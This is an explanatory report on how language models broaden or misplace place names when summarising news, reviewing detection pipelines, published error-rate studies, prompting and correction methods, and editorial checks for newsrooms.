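- **Empty places.** Population is a poor guide to the location of a forest fire or a shipwreck, for which land or sea area would work better.
- **Vague regions.** "The Middle East" has no single population.

Measuring truth and detail separately is still better than relying on one similarity score. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model that scores how closely the facts in two texts match. The model gave 0.45 to a football summary that experts had rated fully consistent, because the summary left out details from the article. It gave 0.89 to a summary that experts had rated 2 out of 5. That summary used the right names from an article about Liverpool but made false claims about a player and drugs.

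### Do the checkers of 2026 cover broadened places?

There seems to be no published test of a factuality checker on place names that a news summary has replaced with larger regions. The closest is in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which has a category for over-generalisation. Under its instructions, test texts should contain claims limited to a particular region, period or group of customers. In the example, the use of digital advice rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region, and a summary might report a general rise of 12%. This resembles the mistake about French schools, but the texts are about finance, and the summary omits the region instead of naming a larger one.

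*InFi-Check* (2026) covers the omission of places. One of its artificial errors shortens "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" to "In France, he wrote his last work". Training a checker on such examples may help it detect missing places, but replacing both countries with a region, as in "In Europe, he wrote his last work", would be a different problem because that sentence is true.

A news version of the over-generalisation test would be easy to build. Researchers could write short articles with claims about one town and create three summaries of each, one that keeps the town, one with a true generalisation and one with a false generalisation. A checker should flag only the false generalisation. Until such a test exists, a good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a checker handles broadened places well.

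### Combining the methods

The pipeline below uses each method for the part it does best. Event extraction pairs the places, the gazetteer shows whether one contains the other, and the entailment checker and model judge assess the sentence.

```
for each sentence S in the summary:
  for each place name R in S:
    P = most exact place in the article for the same event
    if there is no P:
        send to a person: possible added place
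    else if R and P are the same place:
        record "kept"
    else if the gazetteer match for R or P is uncertain,
            or R has vague or disputed borders:
        send to a person
    else if R does not contain P:
        send to a person: narrowed, swapped or wrong region
    else:
        record "broadened" and log2(population of R / population of P)
        facts = containing regions of all places in the article
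        E = result of entailment checker on (article + facts, S)
        J = label from model judge on (article + facts, S)
        if E = entailed and J = TRUE
           and R only gives a location
           and S has no quantifier, number, "only", "first" or superlative:
            record "true generalisation"
        else if E = contradicted and J = FALSE:
            record "false generalisation" and send for correction
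        else:
            send to a person

if the summary never gives the main event's location:
    record "omitted"
```

If R replaces several places, the pipeline tests containment for each of them and uses their combined population to calculate the lost detail.

"A water main burst in France" should pass as a true generalisation with a loss of 7 bits. "Every school in France closed" should go for correction if both checkers find the contradiction. If only one finds it, the sentence goes to a person. If both wrongly approve the sentence, it still goes to a person because it contains the word "every".

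People also have to decide whether some names refer to a place or an actor. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* analysed 150 mistakes by software for this task and found that even the standard datasets label names differently. When a country's name stands for its government, one dataset labels it literal and the other does not. If the judge isn't sure that a name only gives a location, a person should read the sentence.

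How much work this saves depends on the error rates. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 broadened names are false generalisations, and that the pipeline flags 80% of these and 10% of the 860 true ones. It would catch 112 false generalisations, miss 28, and wrongly flag 86 true ones. An editor would read 198 sentences instead of 1,000, and more than half of them would contain an error.

These rates are invented, and a newsroom has to measure its own against human labels. The labelled sentences should include a random sample of those the pipeline passed, because any errors it missed are among them. If editors check 300 passed sentences and find nine false generalisations, about 3% of passed sentences are wrong, and the newsroom can decide whether that is acceptable.

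## What published studies report about frequency

No published study seems to report how often language models broaden place names in news summaries. Researchers have instead counted generalisations of every kind in human-written summaries, and errors of every kind in model-written news text. Those counts set only loose limits on how common the problem can be.

### How often people generalise

A model's rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. *Beyond Paraphrasing* (Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) cites a 2002 study by Jing that lists six operations human summarisers perform on a text: shortening sentences, combining them, changing their grammar, rewording them, reordering the content, and making a phrase more general or more specific.

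The TESA dataset contains about 5,300 general phrases that people wrote to replace names, including 2,041 for places. It can't show how often people choose such phrases unprompted, because Jumel and colleagues asked for them. They took groups of two to six names from New York Times articles of 2006 and 2007, showed each group to three paid online workers, and asked them to complete a sentence with a phrase that covered the whole group. Workers could answer that no phrase fitted, and the researchers dropped a group if two of the three did so. The researchers first tried to collect phrases that journalists had already used, but their automatic searches found too many false matches.

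The dataset is more useful for showing which phrases people prefer. González and colleagues list the most frequent answers for places, which include "middle eastern countries" for Israel and Lebanon and "african countries" for Ethiopia and Somalia. Like "a French city", these phrases name a kind of place instead of a region, but the task encouraged this by asking for a phrase that refers to the listed places themselves.

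González and colleagues then searched for such phrases in a large collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles with human-written summaries. They reported that up to 15% of the article–summary pairs could contain one, but their low and high estimates are far apart:

| Where the general phrase appears | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In both the article and the summary | 0.64% | 10.95% |
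| Only in the summary | 1.13% | 4.99% |

For the low estimate, the software searched for one pattern, a general phrase directly before a list of names, as in "west African countries - Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea". Nearly all of these matches were correct, but the pattern misses most other cases. For the high estimate, the software also accepted looser patterns, such as two names in one sentence with a general phrase nearby. Most of the looser patterns were right only 20–80% of the time, which inflates the estimate. But the software recognised only phrases that occur in TESA, so González and colleagues think they probably undercounted. The 15% figure is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

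Few of the phrases concern places. González and colleagues list the five most frequent phrases of each type in their test articles. Those for people, such as "women" and "the pair", occur 1,078 times, those for organisations 109 times and those for places 64 times, so places make up about 5% of the total. If places also made up 5% of all the cases in the high estimate, fewer than one summary in 100 would contain a general phrase for several places. This is only a guess, because the lists leave out rarer phrases and the software did not check that each phrase stood for particular names. The search also required at least two names, so it would not have counted "France" in place of "Lyon".

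Zeweniuk and colleagues counted generalisations of a single detail. They took short statements from human-written summaries and compared each one with the source passages that earlier annotators had matched to it. If the statement and the passage entailed each other, the pair was a paraphrase. If both described the same event but only the passage entailed the statement, it was a generalisation. For example, "a gas leak in France" would be a generalisation of "a gas leak in Lyon". A third label, conclusion, covered new information that follows from the passage.

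| Collection | Summaries | Paraphrase | Generalisation | Conclusion | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC (news) | 12 | 65.3% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| MultiNews (news) | 16 | 60.6% | 12.5% | 16.2% | 10.7% |
| FewSum (business reviews) | 17 | 55.8% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 14.1% |

About one statement in eight in the news summaries was a generalisation. Most of these probably don't involve places. In Zeweniuk and colleagues' example, investigators trying to find out "what led to the deaths" become investigators "working on a case".

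Their figures also cover only true generalisations, because the passage has to entail the statement. "Every school in France closed" would probably be classed as "not aligned", along with anything else the passage didn't support. One annotator did most of the labelling. A second labelled three of the summaries and agreed with 81.5% of the classifications. When a statement matched several passages, the researchers assumed the writer had used the one that needed the least change, so the figures for generalisation are more likely to be too low than too high.

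Journalists make false generalisations too. A 2008 review for the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, examined news stories that concerned only England but sounded as if they applied to the whole UK. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own schools and health services, so a report that "the government" is changing school exams can be wrong for millions of viewers. There seems to be no comparable count for human-written summaries. A newsroom that counts a model's false generalisations could produce one by having editors summarise some of the same articles and checking their summaries the same way.

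### Whether models generalise where people do

In 2022, summarisation models rarely produced the same general phrases as people unless they could copy them from the article. González and colleagues tested three models, BART, PEGASUS and T5, on articles whose human-written summaries contained a general phrase. They scored the models from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a model produced exactly the phrases in the human summaries and no others. The scores were 28–31 when the phrase appeared in the article and below 4 when it did not.

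Zeweniuk and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models on 26 topics, 16 of them from news. They checked which statements from the human summaries also appeared in the models' summaries:

| Model | Human paraphrases reproduced | Human generalisations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 35.5% |
| PRIMERA | 35.1% | 16.7% |

The table doesn't show that models generalise less than people do. Suppose a person summarises an article about floods with "Floods hit three French towns". A model's summary might fail to match this statement because it names all three towns, which is more specific, or because it reads "Floods hit southern France", which is vaguer. The comparison would also miss cases where a model generalised a detail that the person had kept.

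Zeweniuk and colleagues could not label the models' own generalisations, because nobody had matched the statements in those summaries with passages in the sources. Their results show that models seldom generalise in the same way as people, but they acknowledge that the results don't establish whether models' summaries contain generalisations. The 34% for GPT-4o mini therefore measures overlap with human summaries, not the rate at which the model generalises.

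### Errors in 41,331 browser summaries

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* reports the largest count of errors in news summaries. Xia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compare each one with the article. GPT-5.5 labelled a sentence "supported" if the article backed every fact in it, "contradicted" if the article conflicted with at least one fact, and "unverifiable" if the article neither confirmed nor ruled out some fact. On 880 sentences that people also labelled, GPT-5.5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

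| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| All three | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

The 26.5% is the average of the three browsers' figures. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced far more summaries in which every sentence was supported, so which browser did better depends on whether one counts sentences or summaries. The differences in sentence accuracy between browsers remained after Xia and colleagues allowed for topic, the outlet's political leaning and text length.

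Stories about world affairs had a lower share of supported sentences (81.1%) than stories about courts (85.7%). Trouble with foreign place names is not an obvious explanation for the gap, because stories about guns (80.7%) and the environment (81.6%) scored about as low as world affairs.

An annotator read the 880 sentences, which came from 90 summaries of 30 articles, and found 19 contradicted and 144 unverifiable. The annotator then sorted these unsupported sentences by type of problem. The scheme has no category for broadened places, so the last column below is an inference about where they would fit.

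| Type of error | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Could it include a broadened place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 11 | 40 | Yes, if a country gets the credit for a city's decision |
| Overclaim or overinterpretation | 0 | 37 | Yes, if a local rule or figure becomes national |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 | Yes, if the region is simply the wrong word |
| Accurate added context | 0 | 19 | Only a true generalisation |
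| Other information on the web page | 0 | 19 | Possibly, if a caption or video title names the region |
| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 | Unlikely |
| Correction of the article's mistake | 1 | 0 | Unlikely |

Xia and colleagues print ten examples, one for each type in each group. None broadens a place, but three add one. Two are the Redwood City and "Indian" stock indices examples. In the third, a summary of an article about Donald Trump's trial in Manhattan mentioned separate proceedings in Michigan that the article did not.

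The example closest to a broadened place is a broadened group of people. An article linked the success of Russian disinformation to countries with large "Russian minorities", and the summary changed this to "Russian-speaking minorities". Many people who speak Russian are not ethnically Russian, so the summary's phrase includes people the article's does not. The annotator classed this as inaccurate wording.

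True generalisations are even harder to find in these figures, because GPT-5.5 could label "A gas leak in France" as either supported or unverifiable. The 82.8% of sentences labelled supported may therefore include many that dropped a city's name.

The study also used political stories from mostly national American outlets, which probably mention few villages and small towns. So a regional newspaper can't assume its own summaries would have similar error rates.

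### News questions put to chat assistants

Broadcasters have reported error rates that look much higher. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025). They judged that 51% of the answers had significant issues, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, which the article describes as incorrect statements, numbers and dates. The article gives no separate figure for places.

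The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union repeated the exercise on a larger scale for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated 2,709 answers that the same four assistants gave to 30 questions in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Assistant or type of issue | Answers with a significant issue |
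|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% |
| Copilot | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 36% |
| Perplexity | 30% |
| Sourcing, all assistants | 31% |
| Accuracy, all assistants | 20% |
| Missing context, all assistants | 14% |

Sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a source that doesn't support the claim, affected 72% of Gemini's answers and explain most of its high figure. In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second.

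Assistants did comparatively well on simple questions about geography. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, as did 18% of those about whether Türkiye is in the EU, compared with 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. An assistant can answer simple geography questions correctly and still apply a figure to the wrong area, as ChatGPT did when it gave the UK's seven bird flu cases as the total for "the UK and Europe".

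That answer is the only one of the 15 examples of general inaccuracy in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* that falsely generalises a place. The editors chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of error, so one in 15 isn't an estimate of how often this kind occurs.

The same kind of mistake can occur without a place name, when a model applies a finding about one group to a larger group. The toolkit reports that ChatGPT said climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. In the source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

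The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Later rounds would be more useful for studying place generalisation if reviewers recorded errors of geographic scope separately.

### Why the error rates are so far apart

The EBU concluded that AI "routinely misrepresents news content", while Xia and colleagues called browser summaries "broadly accurate". These conclusions differ partly because Xia and colleagues reported the share of sentences with a problem, about 17%, while the EBU reported the share of whole answers with one.

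The browsers do much worse when errors are counted by summary. On average, 73.5% of their summaries contained at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. This is close to the 81% of assistants' answers that had some kind of issue, but the two standards differ. Xia and colleagues counted harmless additions such as "Indian", whereas the broadcasters' journalists also looked for missing context and opinions presented as facts.

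The gap is also small for more serious errors. If summaries average about ten sentences and 2.5% of sentences contain a contradiction, up to about a quarter of summaries could contain one, compared with the 20% of assistants' answers that had a significant accuracy issue. Many of the contradictions were minor, such as a plural in place of a singular. Even so, these figures give only weak support to Xia and colleagues' view that the broadcasters' studies made AI news summaries look worse than they are.

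The tasks also differ: a browser summarises the page that the reader has open, while an assistant first has to find, choose and combine sources. In one of the toolkit's examples, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" based on a BBC page from 2006. A browser would make that mistake only if the reader had opened the old page. Combining sources probably also makes false generalisations more likely, because an assistant that draws on one article about the UK and another about Europe can apply a UK figure to Europe.

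Differences in dates and reviewers add to the uncertainty. The browser summaries date from about nine months after the assistants' answers, so newer models may have written them. GPT-5.5 judged nearly all the summaries, while journalists judged every answer. To measure the effect of the task alone, researchers would have to give the same model the same articles, once as open pages to summarise and once as sources for questions, and have the same people check both.

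### What share could be broadened places

No published error rate can be divided into broadened places and everything else. The table shows where each study would probably have counted them:

| Study | True generalisation of a place | False generalisation of a place |
|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | Counted only if it replaces several names | Counted in the same way, as with the "Caribbean tour" |
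| Zeweniuk and colleagues | Generalisation | Not aligned |
| Xia and colleagues | Supported or unverifiable | Contradicted or unverifiable |
| BBC and EBU | No issue, or missing context | Accuracy issue |

A rough upper limit for false generalisations in the 880 sentences from browser summaries is 13%. This counts all 115 sentences with attribution errors, overclaims or inaccurate wording, the three types of error most likely to include false generalisations. The lower limit is zero, since none of the published examples is a broadened place. The true share is probably much nearer to zero, because many attribution errors concern who said something, not where it happened.

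The bird flu answer shows that the share for the assistants is above zero. The 20% of answers with a significant accuracy issue is a rough upper limit for serious cases, but not for generalisations that are still true, because these studies could have counted them as correct.

Another team could narrow the range for browser summaries without a new study on the same scale by labelling the place pairs in the 880 sentences from Xia and colleagues' public data. If 2% of the sentences contained a false generalisation, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3% to 3.2%. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the sentences come from only 30 articles. The team would also need to add local stories, which are scarce in this sample.

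## Instructing and constraining a model to keep place names

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how to stop a model from replacing "Lyon" with "France" in a summary. But researchers have tested ways to prevent or correct invented and wrong names, and four of these might also work on broadened places. A team can write a more exact instruction, give the model a list of names, generate several summaries and choose one, or correct faulty summaries in a second pass. These are listed roughly in order of the resources they need, and each can also cause new errors.

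### A more exact instruction

A request to "summarise this article" leaves open who the readers are and how exact the places should be. This prompt settles both:

```
Summarise the article in at most [60] words for [readers in France].

1. Find the main event and the most specific place the article gives
   for it, down to a town or district but not a street address.
2. Name that place in the first sentence.
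3. Use a larger region only for several places that you have no room
   to list. The region must contain all of them.
4. If these readers may not know the place, keep its name and add
   the region: "Guéret, in central France".
5. Keep every decision, rule, figure and ranking with the place
   the article gives for it.
6. If the article's sources disagree about the place, name the
   smallest area that contains all the possibilities, and state
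   that the exact place is unclear.

Article: [full text]
```

Naming the intended readers matters because a model may otherwise write for people who live far away. The limit in rule 1 keeps out street addresses, which few readers need and which could identify a private home.

Nobody has measured the effect of this prompt, but there is evidence against just asking for accuracy. The prompt that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". With it, 87 of DeepSeek's 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 46 after a plain request. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind, but they did not test this.

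Li and colleagues had more success with the narrower instruction to use only the given text. They measured a different error, so the two studies are only weak evidence that specific rules work better than general appeals.

The new risk is that the model names a specific but wrong place. Many agency reports open with the city where the reporter filed the story. If a report on a gas leak in Lyon begins with "PARIS", a model that has to name a place in its first sentence might use Paris. That would be worse than "France", which is less specific but correct.

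### A list of names from the article

Software can extract the names from an article and add them to the prompt. *NewsLensAI*, a short AAAI 2026 paper by Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh, tested this on 1,500 news articles. The prompt listed the extracted people, organisations, locations and dates under the heading "Important Entities".

For LLaMA 3, the list raised the overlap between the names in the summary and those in the article from 93.1% to 98.7% and reduced invented names by about 60%. Gemini 1.5 reached 97.5% with the list, but the paper gives no figure without it, so the list's effect on Gemini is unknown.

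The two results for LLaMA 3 are also hard to reconcile. If overlap means the share of a summary's names that occur in the article, the share absent from it fell from 6.9% to 1.3%, a drop of 81% instead of 60%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It has no human evaluation or separate figures for places. A measure of overlap would not detect that a summary had replaced "Lyon" with "France" if the article contained both.

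An earlier study found that the quality of the list matters. Lin and Zeldes (2024), in *GUMsley*, told GPT-4 to "make sure to include" three names in its summary. In one version, the names came from experts who had marked what human-written summaries mentioned, and in another GPT-4 chose them itself. Lin and Zeldes scored the summaries from 0 to 1 on how well their names matched the experts' choices:

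| Names supplied | All kinds of text | News only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Chosen by GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Chosen by experts | 0.59 | 0.54 |

GPT-4's own lists didn't help. The experts' lists helped overall but made little difference for news, though the test included only 24 documents of 12 kinds, so very few were news articles. Lin and Zeldes also report that supplying names reduced invented ones, mainly in less common kinds of text such as textbooks and travel guides. When GPT-4 chose the names, it tended to pick people. A model asked for an article's most important names may therefore leave out the location of the main event, so a newsroom should ask for that separately.

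A list can also lead a model to misuse the names on it. In *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*, Xu, Karim and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to pick out an article's key phrases and added 10–20 of them to the prompt. People checked 50 summaries that Claude Instant wrote of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and found that the phrases raised the share of important facts covered from 43.8% to 52.4%. But an automatic faithfulness score for the same kind of articles fell slightly for Claude Instant (83.8 to 82.3) and Mistral 7B (88.8 to 87.0), and rose only for Falcon 40B (67.7 to 75.0).

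Mistral sometimes ignored a negation around a listed phrase. If an article reports that schools closed in Lyon but not in Villeurbanne, a bare list of the two names could lead to "Schools closed in Lyon and Villeurbanne". Mistral also tended to work in every phrase it received, so a list of twenty places could fill a short summary with places that don't matter. A safer list is short and includes what happened in each place:

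```
Lyon: a water main burst; every school closed
Villeurbanne: schools stayed open
```

The list should contain only names from the article. When Xu and colleagues added phrases that appeared in the human-written summary but not in the article, Claude Instant's faithfulness score on CNN and Daily Mail articles fell further, from 82.3 to 78.8.

The model can also write the list itself. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained models to list the names a summary would use, in order, before writing it. Their software then deleted any name that was not in the article, and the model wrote its summary from the shortened list. The summaries were rated more faithful than those from earlier methods, on both automatic measures and human evaluations.

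A team can do the same with a current model, without any training, by requesting first the list and then the summary. If the list gives "France" for the gas leak, software can catch the mistake before the model writes the summary. The software should replace the name with "Lyon", because deleting it could leave the summary without a location. The summary can still be wrong, since the model may not follow the list.

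### Choosing among several summaries

A model that writes "France" in one summary may write "Lyon" in the next. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, used this variation with an older summariser, BART. They generated 77 summaries of each article and calculated a risk for each one:

risk = 100% − entity precision

A summary's risk is the percentage of its names and quantities that do not occur in the article. The software kept the summaries with the lowest risk, then chose the one of these to which BART had given the highest probability. The table compares the results with BART's usual output. The last row shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

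| Measure | CNN/Daily Mail, usual | CNN/Daily Mail, lowest risk | XSum, usual | XSum, lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names not in the article | 0.5% | 0.003% | 27.7% | 6.9% |
| Summaries with such a name | 3.9% | 0.04% | 52.5% | 21.5% |
| ROUGE-1 | 43.7 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 40.2 |

The drop in ROUGE-1 on XSum doesn't necessarily mean the summaries are worse, because XSum's human-written summaries contain many names that don't appear in the articles. In a check of ten XSum articles, two annotators judged 62% of the names in the chosen summaries correct, compared with 49% in the usual ones.

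Akani and colleagues accept that a reader can infer "USA" from "New York", but their formula still counts "USA" as a risk. This strictness is useful for keeping a summary from replacing a place with a broader region, as four possible summaries of the Lyon gas leak show. The article is the single sentence about the leak, and it doesn't mention France.

| Summary | Names not in the article | Risk |
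|---|---|---|
| A gas leak in Lyon forced 300 people from their homes | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| A gas leak in France forced 300 people from their homes | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| A gas leak in Lyon, France, forced 300 people from their homes | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| A gas leak forced 300 people from their homes | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The formula rejects "France", but it can't distinguish the summary that keeps Lyon from the one that names no place. The choice then depends on the model's probability, which is often higher for shorter texts because it is a product of fewer factors. A team using this method should first discard every summary that lacks the main location.

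With current models, generating a few summaries of each article may be enough to get one that keeps the main place name. If each summary had an independent 15% chance of broadening the place, all five in a set of five would do so for only about one article in 13,000. But if the model always broadened the place in 15% of articles and never in the rest, five summaries would be no better than one. Current models probably fall between these two cases, and a team can check by generating five summaries each for about 50 articles.

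### A second pass that restores the name

A second pass changes only the summaries that fail a check. The checker finds the broadened name and the matching passage in the article, and a model corrects the sentence:

```
Correct the place in this sentence so that it matches the article.
Change no other information.

Sentence:             Every school in France closed.
Place to correct:     France
Passage in article:   Every school in Lyon closed on Tuesday.

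Example:  "French officials closed the bridge"
becomes   "Officials in Grenoble closed the bridge"
```

Experiments on other errors support giving the model both the passage and an example. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) tested two correction systems on 819 news summaries from a collection built by altering names and other details. A language model judged the better system's corrections, scoring them 75 out of 100 when that system could consult the original article, 69 when it used the best search engine and 65 when it had only the model's own knowledge.

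That system, RARR, has six worked examples in its prompt and mostly kept the rest of the summary unchanged. The other, CoVe, has no examples and often added facts or rewrote the text. One of its corrections included a long explanation of what the James Webb Space Telescope is for. The 25 people who rated a sample of ten summaries preferred RARR's, giving them an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for CoVe's.

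Finding the error before correcting it also helps. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* found that a three-step process with a separate detection step worked better than a two-step process without one. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) had a model score a news summary and edit it if necessary, for up to five rounds. Asking the model to quote the faulty words before editing improved the results. Most summaries passed within four rounds, but some that passed still contained errors.

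Lee and colleagues included a category for wrong times and locations, but the model identified such errors too rarely to show whether recognising them helped. With Llama 3.3, their best model by most measures, one automatic faithfulness score rose from 2.43 to 3.64 but another only from 0.795 to 0.803, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Restoring a name can also make a true sentence false. Suppose a storm killed three people in Lyon and two in Grenoble, and the summary reads "The storm killed five people in France". If the checker matches "France" with Lyon alone, the second pass will write "The storm killed five people in Lyon". The checker therefore has to find every place the source mentions within the region, and recheck the edited sentence.

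### When less detail is right

Sometimes a broader name is the more reliable choice. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* describes a method called Selective Abstraction, which makes a claim vaguer when the model is unsure of it. It has four stages:

1. **Generate.** The model writes an answer.
2. **Split.** The model divides the answer into claims that each state one fact.
3. **Abstract.** The model gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100. If a claim falls below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of broader versions, rates those too, and the software takes the first one above the threshold.
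4. **Rebuild.** The model combines the chosen claims into a new text.

The prompt for the third stage gives "Paris", "Île-de-France", "France" and "Europe" as an example of such a series. With invented confidences, it could work like this:

| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The company's first factory was in Paris | 62 |
| The company's first factory was in Île-de-France | 81 |
| The company's first factory was in France | 94 |
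| The company's first factory was in Europe | 98 |

At a threshold of 90, the answer would say "France". At 60 it would keep "Paris", and at 99 it would drop the claim.

The researchers tested the method on biographies and other long factual answers that five models wrote from memory. They measured risk, the share of claims that Wikipedia did not support, and coverage, the share of the original information that remained. Raising the threshold lowers both. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Selective Abstraction reduced this area by 10–36% compared with deleting uncertain claims, with the largest reduction (35.61%) for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

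A person checked 582 of the broadening steps and found that the broader claim followed from the narrower one in 96.2% of them. Invalid steps would probably be more common in news, where a diesel ban in Paris could become a diesel ban in France.

The method makes much less sense when the place name is in the source article, because a summariser can copy "Lyon" instead of relying on memory. Writing "France" would lose detail without making the summary more accurate.

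A model that has never come across Wimblington might give a low confidence score to "The fire was in Wimblington", even though the article says so. For summaries, the score should measure how clearly the article supports the claim. The paper notes that summarisation needs its own definitions of risk and coverage.

Vaguer answers were not always more useful. Model judges compared 100 pairs of answers and rated the abstracted version better in 58 and the original better in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, however, they rated the original better in 12 of 20 pairs and the abstracted version better in three. In many of those 12, the two answers were about equally correct, but the original had more detail or was better organised. A summary that replaces a correctly reported city with a country likewise loses detail without becoming more correct.

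### Which name to use

The right choice depends on what the article says and who will read the summary:

| Situation | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One clear place | The place | "A gas leak in Lyon" |
| Several places in one region, with room to list them | The places | "Floods in Lyon and Grenoble" |
| Several places in one region, without room | Their number and kind, or a region that contains them all | "Floods in four towns in southeastern France" |
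| A name that several places share | The name, plus the region if the article makes clear which place it means | "A robber from Springfield, Maine" |
| Sources that disagree about the place | The smallest area that contains all the possibilities | "An explosion in the Lyon area; reports differ on where" |
| A place the audience will not know | The place and its region | "A gas leak in Lyon, in France" |

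A strict checker may flag "France" in "Lyon, in France" if the article doesn't mention France, so its rules should allow a region when the gazetteer shows that it contains the exact place named next to it.

When several places share a name, leaving out the region is better than guessing it. If neither the article nor the newspaper's location shows which Springfield is meant, "Springfield" alone is incomplete but faithful to the article.

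### A before-and-after trial

A newsroom can test a new instruction by summarising the same articles with both the old and new instructions. Comparing last month's summaries with this month's would confuse the effect of the instruction with changes in the news. The model, temperature and length limit should stay the same, and annotators should not know which instruction produced which summary.

None of the articles should have been used in writing the prompt. Most should have one clear main location. A smaller group should cover several towns or contain conflicting reports, to show whether the new instruction makes the model name a single town when a region would be right.

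Suppose that 400 articles with one clear location give these results:

| Main location in the summary | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 300 | 330 |
| Broadened | 60 | 24 |
| Omitted | 32 | 30 |
| Swapped for a wrong place | 8 | 16 |

Suppose also that both instructions led to a broadened location in 16 of the articles, only the old one did in 44 and only the new one did in eight. With b = 44, c = 8 and n = 400, the fall in the broadening rate and its 95% interval are:

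(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 9 ± 3.4 percentage points

The new instruction clearly reduces broadening, but it doubles the number of wrong places from eight to 16. If 14% of the broadened names were false, as in the earlier worked example, the 36 fewer cases of broadening would remove only about five false statements, while the extra wrong places would add eight. The summaries would be more specific but slightly less accurate.

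The eight extra errors could be due to chance, so the team should read them. If most involve cities named at the start of agency reports, adding a line to the prompt may fix them, and the team can test the revised prompt on new articles. If broadened places are still common, the team can add a list of names or a second pass and repeat the trial.

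## Checking summaries before publication and the effect on readers

Even a well-tested instruction leaves some wrong place names in summaries, so an editor should compare each summary with its article before publication. Labelling every pair of places would take too long for daily work, but the editor can focus on the statements that a broader place name is most likely to make false.

### An editor's check

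Take this invented report:

> Toulouse city council voted on Thursday to ban wood fires from January. It is the first such ban in the Haute-Garonne department. The council's head of housing said no home in the old town will be exempt.

A model summarises it as "France will ban wood fires from January, the first such ban in the country. No home will be exempt, a government official said." An editor can find the mistakes in four steps:

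1. **Find the main event's place in the article** and compare it with the summary's headline and first sentence. The council voted in Toulouse, which the summary never mentions.
2. **Stop at every "all", "no", "only", "first", number and superlative**, and look up the area that the article gives for it. "First" applies to Haute-Garonne, and "no home" applies to the old town.
3. **Confirm whose law or official it is.** The ban is the council's, and the official works for the city.
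4. **Read the summary as someone in another city would.** A family in Lille would think that it had to stop lighting fires.

The corrected summary is "Toulouse will ban wood fires from January, the first such ban in the Haute-Garonne department. No home in the old town will be exempt, a council official said."

The second step is useful even when the summary has no place name. "No home will be exempt" leaves out the old town without replacing it with a region, so software that only compares place names would miss the omission.

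The third step may require looking outside the article if the official's name or title seems odd. In a story about Barnet, in north London, an AI-driven news site attributed a remark to a councillor it called the vice-chair. The trade publication Press Gazette found that the councillor sits on a different council, Hertsmere in Hertfordshire. Checking Barnet's list of councillors would have exposed the mistake.

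The editor should have the article open while checking the summary. A reporter who knows that the vote was in Toulouse may read "France", think of Toulouse and not notice that readers can't do the same.

### When a correction is due

A broader name that is still true rarely needs a correction. The editor can change "A water main burst in France" to "A water main burst in Lyon" without a note, like any other improvement in wording. Safety warnings are an exception. "Tap water in a French city is unsafe to drink" may be true, but people in Lyon could have drunk the water because they didn't know the warning was for them. The editor should add the city at once and tell readers what changed.

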